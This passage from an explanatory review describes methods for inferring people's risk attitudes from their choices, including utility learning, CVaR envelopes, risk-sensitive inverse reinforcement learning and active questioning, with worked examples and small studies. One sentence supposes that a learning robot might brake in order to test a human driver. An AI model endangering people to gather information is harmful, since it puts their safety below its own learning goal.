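CATY-UL needs someone to propose the candidates. The other algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, starts from any increasing function and adjusts it until the gap is close to zero. It repeats four operations:

1. Find the best plan for the current candidate function.
2. Simulate that plan many times and record how often it ends at each total.
3. Lower the utility of totals that the plan reaches more often than the person does, and raise the utility of totals that the person reaches more often.
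4. Replace the result with the nearest function that is still increasing, has fixed end points and is nowhere too steep.

The adjustment in the third operation is a gradient step, a small move in the direction that reduces the gap fastest. The direction is easy to find because expected utility is a sum of utilities weighted by how often each total occurs. If the plan ends at some total 30% of the time and the person ends there 10% of the time, lowering the utility of that total by 0.1 reduces the gap by 0.02.

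In the client's case, a machine might start from the straight line, which gives the sure $80,000 a utility of 0.30. The best plan for this candidate is to take the gamble, which ends at $50,000 or $150,000 with equal probability, whereas the client always ends at $80,000. With a step size of 0.1, the utility of $80,000 rises to 0.40, and the fourth operation restores the end points to 0 and 1. Another step raises it to 0.50, which equals the gamble's expected utility. TRACTOR-UL reports the average of all the candidates, so the early ones count for less as the steps add up.

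If the machine had started from the curve for γ = 3, the gap would have been zero and the curve would not have moved. The answer therefore depends partly on the starting point. Lazzati and Metelli saw the same dependence when they ran TRACTOR-UL on a real person's choices from three different starting functions. The recovered curves had similar shapes but lay in different places. They also ran the algorithm on simulated tasks with up to 1,000 states and 20 actions. Larger tasks took more computing time but no more steps, while adding environments increased the number of steps.

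### A study with 15 people

To see whether people behave as the model assumes, Lazzati and Metelli gave 15 members of their laboratory a game with four levels and five turns. Players start on the second level. On each turn they can collect a modest payment and stay where they are, collect twice as much with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The modest payment is €0 on the lowest level, then €30, €100 and €500. The participants knew all the rules and odds, but they didn't play for money. They answered 33 questions about what they would do given their level, turn and winnings so far.

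Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on their past winnings. The usual models cannot produce such answers, so the finding supports the enlarged state. We can't infer from it how common the pattern is, because the participants were colleagues with technical training. Even in a random sample of the public, 10 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share from about 38% to 88%.

The study also can't show that the curve of a utility function caused the pattern. Participants apparently answered each question only once, so a careless participant might seem to take winnings into account. Answers might also vary with the total if someone judged gains and losses from a reference point, as in prospect theory, and felt freer to gamble with money they had just won. The five people whose answers did not vary could have had straight or exponential utility functions, or curves too slight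 to change their answers.

Lazzati and Metelli then compared four utility functions by the size of the gap each left, as a percentage of the best achievable expected utility. Three were the same for every participant. The fourth was specific to each participant, and the researchers derived it from eight extra questions. In each, the participant stated what chance of winning €5,000 would be just as good as a sure sum between €10 and €2,000.

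| Utility function | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Square root (cautious) | 13% |
| Participant's own, from the extra questions | 22% |
| Straight line (neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk seeking) | 45% |

The straight line assumes that the participants wanted only to earn as much as possible on average. If so, their answers cost them 28% of the attainable winnings. The square root reduces the gap to 13%, which suggests that they were cautious in the game. Because a gap remains, the typical participant either planned imperfectly or had a differently shaped curve.

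More surprisingly, the square root fitted 12 of the 15 people better than the functions derived from their own answers. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people may be unable to apply the attitude they have to a single gamble consistently over five turns, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. The two kinds of question may also measure different things, as lottery tasks and self-ratings do. There were exceptions, such as Participant 10, whose own function left a gap of only 2%, against 25% for the square root.

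For participants 4 and 11, all four functions left a gap of 1% or less. These participants' behaviour was as consistent with a taste for risk as with caution, even though the researchers knew every payment and every probability in the game.

*Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study of real decisions, based on play-by-play records from nine seasons of American football's National Football League. On fourth down, a coach can have the team kick the ball or try to gain the remaining yards, which risks giving the other team the ball in a better position. The researchers knew the rewards, which are points, and described a coach's caution by which part of the range of possible outcomes the coach maximises, instead of by a utility curve. Coaches were generally cautious, but less so in the opponent's half of the field, and they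 became bolder over the years.

The score plays the same part in football as past winnings do in the game, since a team far behind late on has little to lose. Sandholtz and colleagues left the score and the remaining time out of the state to keep the problem manageable, but tried to compensate by analysing situations separately by the team's chance of winning.

### How much one environment reveals

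The feasible set contains every utility function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. The client's choice to keep the sure $80,000 shows only that the utility of $80,000 is at least 0.5. Every increasing function that meets this condition is in the set, including the curves for γ = 2 and γ = 3. The set also includes functions that rise steeply up to $80,000 and then bend upwards. A person with such a function would gamble eagerly with larger sums.

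Seeing the client make the same choice a thousand times would not make this set any smaller. This is partial identifiability, the condition in which even unlimited data of one kind leave several answers possible. It does no harm if the machine only has to repeat the choice, because every function in the set gives the sure $80,000 a higher utility than the gamble. But suppose the sure amount falls to $70,000. Its utility is 0.43 at γ = 2 and 0.55 at γ = 3, while the gamble is still worth 0.5. A machine using γ = 2 would therefore gamble with the client's money and one using γ = 3 would not, although both values are consistent with the earlier choice.

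Lazzati and Metelli prove that this kind of problem can arise in several ways. One is when a machine uses the recovered utility function in a setting where the probabilities are different but the rewards are the same. In their example, a person prefers equal chances of $0, $25, $75 and $100 to an even chance of $25 or $75. (The dollar amounts are a rescaling of the rewards in the proof.) Two utility functions fit this choice. Both give $100 a utility of 1.99, but the first gives $75 a utility of 0.02 and the second 0.99. If the alternative then becomes a 30% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, no plan is optimal under both functions. Switching has the higher expected utility under the first, by 0.60 to 0.51, and staying has the higher expected utility under the second, by 0.75 to 0.60.

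The same can happen if the rewards change but the probabilities don't. Here, a difference in the utility of a single outcome, 0.9 in one function and 0.8 in the other, is enough to reverse the best choice.

A machine can go wrong even in the original environment if it looks for any plan that scores well under the function it has recovered. Suppose a person takes a sure $50 over a 9% chance of $100. One feasible function gives $50 a utility of 0.1 and $100 a utility of 1.11, which makes the two options almost equal. Under this function, a machine could choose the gamble with almost no loss of utility. But the person's real function might give $50 a utility of 1.099 and $100 a utility of 1.1. The gamble would then lose them a full point of utility, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2.

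A machine may also use a recovered function to judge how well other plans would suit the person, and here too, functions that fit the same choices can give very different results. Someone who takes a sure $200 over a sure $100 does not reveal how good $100 would have been. Its utility could be 0.1 or 1.1 on the same scale.

These proofs show only that such cases exist. Some of them use very odd utility functions, and few people would value $75 hardly more than $25 but $100 a hundred times as much. A machine that considered only smooth, plausible curves would run into fewer extreme disagreements, but the client's case shows that it would still run into some, since γ = 2 and γ = 3 are both ordinary values.

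A machine that only has to act in the environment where it watched the person can copy the behaviour directly instead of choosing among the feasible utility functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, train a machine to reproduce the person's whole distribution of total winnings, including its spread and its worst cases. They prove that a policy based on the current state, the time step and the winnings so far can do this exactly, however complicated the person's own policy is. But the copy gives no guidance once the environment changes, which is when a machine would have most use for a utility function.

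### What several environments add

Behaviour in more than one environment can shrink the feasible set, because the function has to fit all of it. The investor from the portfolio example shows how this works. If the investor can choose any share, and γ is constant, a holding of 50% pins γ down to exactly 3. Suppose instead that their pension plan offers only three funds, with 25%, 50% and 75% in stocks. With returns of 6% above the safe rate and a volatility of 20%, the values of the three funds are

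V(25%) = 1.5% − 0.125% × γ

V(50%) = 3% − 0.5% × γ

V(75%) = 4.5% − 1.125% × γ

The middle fund is the best of the three for any γ between 2.4 and 4. An observer who sees the investor choose it can conclude only that γ lies in that range, even though assuming a constant γ rules out every other shape of curve.

A new environment helps the observer only if the remaining candidates would behave differently in it. Suppose the volatility rises to 30%. Every investor with a γ between 2.4 and 4 moves to the 25% fund, so the observer learns nothing from the move. But if the plan instead replaces its funds with two new ones, holding 40% and 60% in stocks, investors with a γ above 3 choose the first and those with a γ below 3 choose the second. A single choice then narrows the range, because an investor who picks the 40% fund must have a γ between 3 and 4.

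This suggests choosing the environments deliberately. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner selects the transition probabilities, observes what an expert does under them, and uses the result to select the next set. The method recovers rewards, not utility functions, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The same idea applies to risk. If an observer could freely set the sure amount the client is offered instead of the gamble, ten well-chosen offers would locate the client's certainty equivalent for the gamble to within about $100, provided the client never made a mistake.

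Lazzati and Metelli prove that a machine can identify a person's utility function exactly if it sees the person's optimal behaviour under every possible starting point, set of transition probabilities and reward. The task needs only three states, two actions and two steps.

The proof uses the method behind the fruit example in the first section, known as the standard gamble: the machine adjusts the chances in a gamble until the person likes it exactly as much as a sure total. Suppose that the task has two steps, with totals from 0 to 2, and that the person's utility is U(x) = √(2x), so that U(2) = 2. The machine doesn't know this. It finds that the person is indifferent between

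- a sure 1.5 and a 54% chance of 2, otherwise 1
- a sure 1 and a 57% chance of 1.5, otherwise 0.5
- a sure 0.5 and a 71% chance of 1, otherwise 0.

Each indifference gives an equation:

U(1.5) = 0.54 × 2 + 0.46 × U(1)

U(1) = 0.57 × U(1.5) + 0.43 × U(0.5)

U(0.5) = 0.71 × U(1)

Three equations with three unknowns have one solution, in which U(1) is about 1.4, the correct value. The machine needs this indirect start because it cannot offer a gamble between 0 and 2. Both branches of a gamble begin with the same action, and so the same reward, which means one branch can't end with the lowest possible total and the other with the highest. Once it has U(1), the machine can find the utility of any other total from one more indifference.

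No real observer could meet these conditions. The totals form a continuous range, so recovering the whole curve takes infinitely many environments. The machine must also see every plan the person considers optimal, including ties, but a choice reveals only the option picked. And the method relies on choices near the point of indifference, where people are most likely to make mistakes or decide on a whim. The theorem does establish that the difficulty lies in the data, because sufficiently varied observations will reveal a person's utility function if it is fixed and the person plans perfectly.

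The laboratory game also capped winnings at €3,000, so a curve recovered from it can't go straight into the portfolio formula, however precisely the machine has identified it. A γ from a lottery list has the same problem.

### When the rewards are unknown too

Utility learning requires the rewards to be known. This is reasonable for an investor, whose reward is money, but a machine that books someone's travel has no measure of how much they mind a long wait at the airport compared with a missed flight. Lazzati and Metelli describe learning the reward and the utility function together as the most interesting and most challenging version of the problem, and they leave it for later work.

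A machine can't separate a person's rewards from their attitude to risk in a single decision. Suppose a person gives the worst outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, and finds a middling outcome as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. The middling outcome might have a reward of 0.6 and the person might be neutral about risk. Or it might have a reward of 0.36 and the person's utility might be the square root of the reward, since √0.36 is also 0.6. The person would make the same choices among gambles over these three outcomes in both cases.

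Sequences help because utility applies to the total reward. This person might be offered either the middling outcome twice or the best outcome once, for a reward of 1. If each middling outcome has a reward of 0.6, two total 1.2, and the person prefers them. If each has a reward of 0.36, two total only 0.72, and the person prefers the best outcome. So a machine that observes enough sequences can rule out some combinations of reward and utility that would look identical in one-off choices.

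It can't count on ruling out all of them, because behaviour may fail to settle the reward even when the attitude to risk is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for a risk neutral person whose choices include some randomness. Take any reward function, pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

Φ(s) − β × (average Φ of the next state)

to the reward for each action. This amounts to paying a bonus for being in a state and charging for the bonus that is expected to follow. The payments and charges cancel over time, so the new reward function leads to exactly the same behaviour as the old one, however much data the observer has. Extra knowledge can remove the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report that the reward is fully identifiable if the observer knows of some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state, but such knowledge may be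 hard to come by for travel plans or housework.

When the rewards are unknown, the enlarged state can't include a running total of them, so the machine has to remember the whole history of states and actions. The laboratory game has four levels and three actions, so there could be as many as 12⁴, or 20,736, such histories before the fifth turn.

Researchers have therefore usually fixed one of the two unknowns and learned the other. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) recover a probability distribution for the reward of each action, but they choose the attitude to risk in advance. In most of their experiments, the learner's objective depends only on the worst 5% of results. Even with the attitude fixed, many rewards can fit the observed choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2026) address this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form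 Reward Centroids* by using a centroid, a kind of average, of the feasible rewards to act in new environments.

Assuming a fixed attitude to risk is safe only if the assumption is roughly right. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this for robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. They generated preferences from users who gave extra weight to rare bad events and to losses, as in the later version of prospect theory. Learners that assumed expected utility inferred rewards that led to substantially worse decisions than those inferred by learners that allowed for the users' sensitivity to risk. These experiments are preliminary, but they illustrate a general danger. If a machine assumes that a cautious person is neutral to risk, it has to explain their caution in some other way, and it may conclude that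 they dislike collisions more than they do.

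## How is caution inferred when it is modelled as weight on bad outcomes?

Utility learning models all of a person's caution as the curve of a utility function. Researchers in robotics and finance have often modelled it instead as extra weight on bad outcomes, as the rank-dependent theories in the first section do. Between 2017 and 2023 they developed several methods for inferring these weights from behaviour, and tested them mostly on simulated agents and in driving simulators. This work usually describes outcomes as costs, so the person prefers lower numbers.

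### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single score, and the person picks the option with the lowest score. The ordinary average is one example. In 1999 the mathematician Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed four conditions that make a risk measure coherent:

- If one option never costs more than another, its score is no higher.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the score by the same amount.
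- Doubling every cost doubles the score, and likewise for any other multiple.
- Two uncertain costs together score no more than the sum of their separate scores, so it never hurts to diversify.

Every coherent risk measure also has a dual form, in which the score is the worst average cost over a set of probability distributions:

ρ(Z) = the highest value of q₁z₁ + q₂z₂ + … + qₙzₙ for any q in P

Here z₁ to zₙ are the possible costs, q is a probability distribution over them, and the set P is the risk envelope. A risk-neutral person's envelope contains only the true distribution. At the other extreme, the envelope contains every distribution, and the score is the worst possible cost.

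The best-known coherent measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst share α of cases. Suppose a driver is following another car closely. The leading car may keep its speed, accelerate, change lanes or brake, with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 10% and 30%, and these would cost the driver 1, 2, 4 and 10 points. With α = 0.5, the worst half of cases consists of all the braking, all the lane changes and a third of the accelerations:

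CVaR = (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.5 = 7.2

Dividing by 0.5 is the same as doubling the probabilities of the worst outcomes. In general, the envelope for CVaR contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its true probability. The table shows the worst distribution in the envelope for several values of α.

| α | Keeps speed | Accelerates | Changes lanes | Brakes | CVaR |
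|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk neutral) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 or less (worst case) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

If hanging back loses the driver 6 points whatever the leading car does, a risk-neutral driver follows closely and a driver with α = 0.5 hangs back. The choice switches at α = 0.65. CVaR can also account for the client who priced an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000 at $75,000, since $75,000 is the average over the worst two thirds of cases.

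An envelope can also describe people who don't know the probabilities. In a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether red or black wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences. For the second urn, a person with an envelope uses a low probability of red when red wins and a low probability of black when black wins, so they prefer the first urn both times.

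Coherence has awkward consequences when the cost is simply money. Halving an investor's share in stocks halves the score of the return above the safe rate, so if some stocks are better than none, more are always better. If the returns in the portfolio example follow a normal distribution, an investor with an α above about 0.83 would hold as many stocks as possible and one with a lower α would hold none, so neither would choose 50%. The conditions also imply that past winnings and the size of the stakes make no difference, but Lazzati and Metelli found otherwise in their game, as did Holt and Laury with their larger prizes. Researchers can avoid these results by applying the risk measure to a curved cost function, but then they have to know or infer that curve as well.

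### Ruling out probabilities one choice at a time

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) infer the envelope by elimination. The machine starts with every possible distribution and rules some out with each choice it observes.

Suppose that a leading car will either brake or not, and that the driver behind chooses a gap of d metres, from 0 to 10. The cost is (10 − d)² if the car brakes and d² if it doesn't. For a driver who uses a single probability of braking, q, the best gap is 10q metres. If the machine sees the driver choose 4 metres, it looks for a probability that would make this gap the best one. The only such probability is 40%, at which the average cost is 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 16, or 24. If the envelope also contained a probability of 50%, the worst average at 4 metres would be 26, and the driver could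 have lowered it by leaving a larger gap. The machine therefore rules out every q that gives an average above 24:

36q + 16(1 − q) ≤ 24, so q ≤ 0.4

When there are more outcomes and controls, the machine finds this limit by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Each choice adds one linear inequality, and the distributions that satisfy all of them form the estimated envelope. If the person always chooses optimally, this estimate contains the true envelope.

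It may contain much more. From a gap of 4 metres, the machine can't tell whether the driver considers every probability from 10% to 40% or believes that the chance of braking is 40%. Singh and colleagues prove that, given enough varied observations and costs of a suitable shape, the estimated envelope will predict the person's choices exactly, but not that it will match the true envelope. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, however, the estimate came close to the true envelope after about 20 observations.

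If the costs are unknown too, the machine treats them as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds. The inequalities are then no longer linear, because they contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown weights. Singh and colleagues make them linear again by treating each product as one unknown. If a driver gives braking a probability of 0.6 and distance a weight of 0.3, the machine estimates their product, 0.18. Since the weights sum to 1 and so do the probabilities, adding up the products for braking across all features gives 0.6, and adding up the products for distance across all outcomes gives 0.3. The method doesn't force all the products to be consistent with one another, so the answer is approximate, but the estimated weights came close to the true ones in a simulation with 200 observations.

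Elimination doesn't work for real driving, because people make mistakes and because an observer sees only how the driver reacted to what happened, not how they would have reacted to something else. For this case Singh and colleagues use a likelihood method, which assumes that better options are more probable but not certain:

probability of a manoeuvre ∝ exp(−k × its risk score)

A higher k means fewer mistakes. In the CVaR example, with k = 1, a driver with α = 0.5 hangs back 77% of the time, and a risk-neutral driver 15%. Seeing a driver hang back once therefore multiplies the odds of α = 0.5 over risk neutrality by about five. The full method adjusts the boundaries of the envelope and the cost weights in small steps until the observed driving is as probable as possible. The resulting envelope is no longer guaranteed to contain the true one.

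### A driving game with ten people

Singh and colleagues tried the likelihood method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car made one of the four manoeuvres at random, with the probabilities in the CVaR example. The participants knew the manoeuvres but not the probabilities. They practised for a minute, then drove for a minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

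For comparison, the researchers fitted a risk-neutral model, which minimised the average cost under the true probabilities. Both models predicted each 1.5-second stretch of the test. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, with errors 2.6% to 22% smaller (10.6% on average). It predicted relative speed better for nine of the ten, and its errors were 11.4% smaller on average.

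The gain was largest for Participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind on average. The envelope inferred for this participant put the probability of braking between 0.5 and 0.85, while the true probability was 0.3. The difference between the models mattered most when the cars were close together. At one point, with less than four car lengths between them, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that the participant would brake, with a probability of about 0.89. The risk-neutral model's predictions were widely spread, and some had the participant closing the gap further.

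The risk-neutral model did clearly better for Participant 2 at four brief moments, all when the cars were five or six lengths apart and a collision was therefore unlikely. The risk-sensitive model predicted braking too early, or smaller changes in speed than the driver made. Singh and colleagues think that more training data would have narrowed the wide range of braking probabilities that led to these errors. The two models performed about equally well for Participant 4, who stayed about three car lengths behind and whose envelope showed no clear bias.

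The two models also gave different estimates of what some drivers wanted. For Participant 5, the risk neutral model gave a weight of 0.19 to not getting too close and 0.23 to not falling behind, while the risk-sensitive model gave 0.07 and 0.64. The participant's true weights are unknown, but this is the pattern to expect if the risk neutral model represented caution as a dislike of being close. For Participant 2, most of the weights were similar in both models, but the risk-sensitive model still predicted much better, so changing the weights did not make up for the lack of a risk measure.

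The comparison favoured the risk-sensitive model, which could adapt its probabilities to each driver, while the risk neutral model had to use the true ones, which the participants had never been told. Participant 2's range didn't include the true probability of braking, so this driver may simply have thought the leading car braked more often than it did. Fitting the risk neutral model's probabilities too would have made the comparison fairer. The sample was also small, and the participants drove in a simulator, where a crash couldn't hurt anyone.

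### Treating the person as a learner

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model the person as someone who learns from experience and reacts differently to good and bad surprises. Their starting point is Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of how good each action is in each state. After every action, it calculates the surprise:

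y = reward + β × (best Q in the next state) − Q

An ordinary learner then moves Q by a small fraction of y. Ratliff and Mazumdar's learner first passes y through a function v. In a simple version, v multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, so a positive κ makes the learner cautious. Suppose that κ is 0.5 and the learner repeatedly takes the gamble between $50,000 and $150,000. Its estimate settles where the good and bad surprises balance:

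0.5 × (150,000 − Q) = 1.5 × (Q − 50,000)

This gives a Q of $75,000, which matches the client's price. The client could therefore be described by this learner, as well as by curved utility with γ = 2, the weighting r(p) = p², or CVaR over the worst two thirds of cases.

Other versions of v use the curve from prospect theory. They can represent a person who avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses, which CVaR cannot. The observer chooses the form of v, takes the rewards as known, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The method calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter every Q, and therefore every choice probability, then adjusts the parameters by gradient steps, as TRACTOR-UL does. Gradient steps can end at a poor solution, so Ratliff and Mazumdar started from five random sets of parameters and kept the best result.

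They tested the method on simulated agents crossing a grid with good and bad squares. With 1,000 recorded trips and the right form of v, the fitted model always reproduced the agent's most likely path. They then fitted an exponential v to 10,000 samples from an agent whose v had the prospect-theory shape. An exponential curve can't bend one way for gains and the other way for losses, but the fitted model still reproduced the most likely path. Its average error in action probabilities was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for a v of the right form. A model can therefore predict someone's usual behaviour correctly and still be wrong about their attitude to risk.

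In a second test, simulated passengers decided whether to take a ride at the current price or wait for a cheaper one. The prices and travel times came from Uber data for Washington, DC. At the highest price level, the price had a 45% chance of being lower three minutes later. Simulated passengers who were more averse to losses were more likely to take the ride at once, and the fitted models again behaved much like the simulated passengers. Neither test used real people's choices.

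### Choosing what to observe next

Seeing the driver choose a 4-metre gap again would give the machine no new information. It has an upper limit of 40% on the probabilities in the driver's envelope, but no lower limit. To find one, it needs a situation in which the outcome is worse if the leading car doesn't brake. Suppose the driver loses an extra 100 points whenever the leading car doesn't brake, whatever the gap. The worst average now comes from the lowest probability of braking in the envelope, so a driver whose lowest probability is 20% chooses a 2-metre gap.

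*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) automates the search for such situations. The method suits robots whose actions create the uncertainty a person faces, such as a leading car that decides when to brake. Each observed choice cuts the envelope from a direction that depends on the costs of the possible outcomes. Before acting, the robot samples the choices the person might make after each of its possible actions and works out the directions of the resulting cuts. It then favours actions likely to lead to cuts from new directions.

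Chen and colleagues compared this active method with random actions on six simulated systems, running each method 30 times per system. The active method's predictions generally improved faster and varied less between runs. They couldn't make the same comparison with human drivers, because people change their driving style between runs as they try to do better. They instead examined a single continuous run by one bold driver, in which the leading car acted at random. The most informative moment came when the driver kept a high speed for about four seconds while approaching the leading car, which implied that the driver thought the leading car was unlikely to brake. At that point the method would have only slightly favoured acceleration, the manoeuvre the researchers considered informative, giving it a probability of 42% against 38% for keeping speed. This is weak evidence that the method would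 help with real people.

It also assumes that the envelope stays the same, although people adjust their expectations as they watch the other car. The robot may also create danger to learn, for instance by braking to see how much room the driver behind has left.

A machine that asks questions can avoid this danger. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, start from a finite list of candidate attitudes, one of which is correct. They prove that for any two candidates there is a question that people with those attitudes would answer differently. The question needs at least three levels of cost. If the only possible losses are $0 and $100, everyone chooses the option with the smaller chance of losing $100, however cautious they are. With a third level, the machine can ask the person to choose between

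- a 50% chance of losing $50
- a 20% chance of losing $100.

A person must choose between a 50% chance of losing $50 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The average losses are $25 and $20, so a risk-neutral person chooses the 20% chance. A person who considers only the worst 20% of cases compares average losses of $50 and $100, so they choose the 50% chance. The preference switches at α = 0.4, where the person considers the worst 40% of cases and the two options are equally bad.

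After each answer, the machine calculates every candidate's regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one by that candidate's standard. If the person above chooses the 50% chance of losing $50, the regret is $5 for the risk neutral candidate and zero for the cautious one. Candidates lose support as their regret adds up. Cheng and colleagues prove that even if the questions are random, all the support eventually goes to the correct candidate.

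In simulations, well-chosen questions identified the correct candidate much faster than random ones did. One method takes the two leading candidates and looks for the question that maximises the product of their regrets, where a candidate's regret is how much worse the other's answer is by its own measure. In the example, the product is 5 × 50, or 250. Reducing the chance of losing $100 from 20% to 17.5% raises it to 7.5 × 37.5, or about 281, so the machine would choose the revised question over the original.

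Cheng and colleagues have in mind robo-advisers, software that recommends investments to clients. Their simulated clients never made mistakes, but real clients would, and most of the questions would be hypothetical. A robo-adviser using this method would in effect give its clients a lottery task, and such tasks have low reliability. Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed, but it doesn't make each answer more reliable.

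### When the rewards themselves vary

The earlier methods treat the cost or reward of a given outcome as fixed. Wu and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) instead infer a distribution of rewards. Most other methods assume that the expert's rewards are at least as high as the learner's on average. Wu and colleagues apply a stricter standard, first-order stochastic dominance, under which the expert must be at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given total reward. They look for reward distributions that violate this standard as little as possible.

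In a small test, a cautious simulated agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward varied widely. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten recorded trips. The method recovered the locations of both goals and the variance of the uncertain reward from these trips. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that also produces a distribution over rewards, did not recover the variance.

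The method also did well on simulated robots that faced rare penalties, such as those for running too fast. A running robot trained with the method on ten demonstrations scored 3,469, close to the expert's 3,540, while one that only copied the expert's actions scored 2,828. The researchers also applied the method to recordings of mice exploring an arena and compared the inferred rewards with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards. The correlation between the average inferred reward and the average dopamine signal was about 0.3.

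None of these results measures how cautious an unknown person is, because the researchers fixed the risk measure in advance. Wu and colleagues report that other risk measures also work if they are not too far from the expert's real attitude, and they leave learning the measure to future work. Singh and colleagues had already learned a risk measure together with cost weights, but only for a game with four possible disturbances and hand-picked cost features.

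A wrong assumption about the risk measure would distort the inferred rewards. Suppose a person values an uncertain, normally distributed reward at 1 point less than its average. An observer who assumes the person considers only the worst 5% of results would infer that the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, while one who assumes the person considers the worst half would infer about 1.25 points from the same behaviour.

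## Why can caution and pessimism produce the same choices?

A wrong assumption about a person's beliefs can distort an inference as badly as a wrong risk measure. Take three investors who each keep 50% of their savings in stocks and agree that stocks have a volatility of 20%. The pessimist expects stocks to beat the safe asset by 3% a year and has a γ of 1.5, the realist expects 6% and has a γ of 3, and the optimist expects 9% and has a γ of 4.5. All three follow the portfolio formula, w* = μ / (γσ²), so halving both μ and γ leaves the share unchanged. A machine that assumes everyone expects 6% will infer a γ of 3 for all of them, which is right for the realist but twice the true figure for the pessimist and two thirds of it for the optimist.

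The mistake does no harm as long as the machine only predicts how these investors will divide their savings and their expectations stay the same. If volatility rises to 30%, the machine predicts that all three will cut their stocks to 22%, and they do. If their pension plan offers only funds with 25%, 50% and 75% in stocks, the machine predicts that they will choose the middle one, and it is right again. Dividing the value of a portfolio by γ shows why:

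V(w) / γ = w(μ/γ) − σ²w²/2

The ratio μ/γ is the same for all three investors, so they rank every possible share in the same order. (A new fee of one percentage point on stocks would separate them, since it takes a third of the pessimist's expected return but only a ninth of the optimist's.)

The mistake starts to matter when the machine combines the inferred γ with its own forecast. Suppose 6% is the best available forecast, and the machine uses it to manage the investors' money. It keeps all three at 50%, although two of them would want something else if they shared its forecast.

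| Investor | Expected excess return | γ | Share they choose | Share they would choose if they expected 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 3% | 1.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Realist | 6% | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Optimist | 9% | 4.5 | 50% | 33% |

The machine has no evidence of an error, because its predictions have been correct and its advice matches what each client already does. Beliefs about volatility cause the same problem. Someone with a γ of 1.5 who expects 6% but thinks volatility is about 28% will also hold 50% in stocks.

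### What bets reveal about beliefs

One way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. The statistician Leonard Savage developed this idea into a general theory in 1954. He proved that if a person's preferences among all possible gambles meet certain conditions, only one set of probabilities and one utility function, apart from the choice of scale, can account for them. In principle, then, choices can reveal beliefs and attitude to risk separately.

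However, small bets would not distinguish the three investors. Suppose that stocks will either beat the safe asset by 26% or fall short of it by 14%. The realist thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, for an average of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%. The pessimist gives the bad outcome a 57.5% chance, and the optimist gives it 42.5%. If each investor has $100,000, with half of it in stocks, each will end with $93,000 in the bad case and $113,000 in the good one, ignoring interest. An extra dollar is therefore worth (113/93)^γ times as much to them in the bad case as in the good one, which is about 1.3 times for the pessimist, 1.8 for the realist and 2.4 for the optimist.

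The two differences cancel out, so all three would pay about 64 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if stocks do badly. An observer who took that price to be the probability each of them gives to stocks doing badly would be wrong about all three.

Larger bets would make the two investors' prices differ, because such bets would change how much wealth each investor has in the bad case. The machine therefore has difficulty with these investors only because its observations aren't varied enough, and the right gambles would reveal what each of them believes.

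### When the value of money depends on what happens

Savage's theorem also assumes that an outcome is equally good in every state of the world, meaning every way the uncertain events might turn out. No number of observed choices can replace this assumption, and it can fail for life insurance. Anna thinks she has a 1% chance of dying this year, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her if she died, because her family would have lost her income. Ben thinks he has a 2% chance of dying, and a dollar is worth almost the same to him either way.

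| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying this year | 1% | 2% |
| Utility of an extra dollar if they die | 2 | 1 |
| Utility of an extra dollar if they live | 1 | 1.01 |
| Chance × utility if they die | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance × utility if they live | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Only the products in the last two rows affect their choices, so Anna and Ben make the same ones. Each will pay up to $19.80 for $1,000 of cover, for instance. The same construction works for utility functions of any shape. With a probability p of dying, the value of a plan that leaves x dollars in case of death and y dollars otherwise is

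p × u_dead(x) + (1 − p) × u_alive(y)

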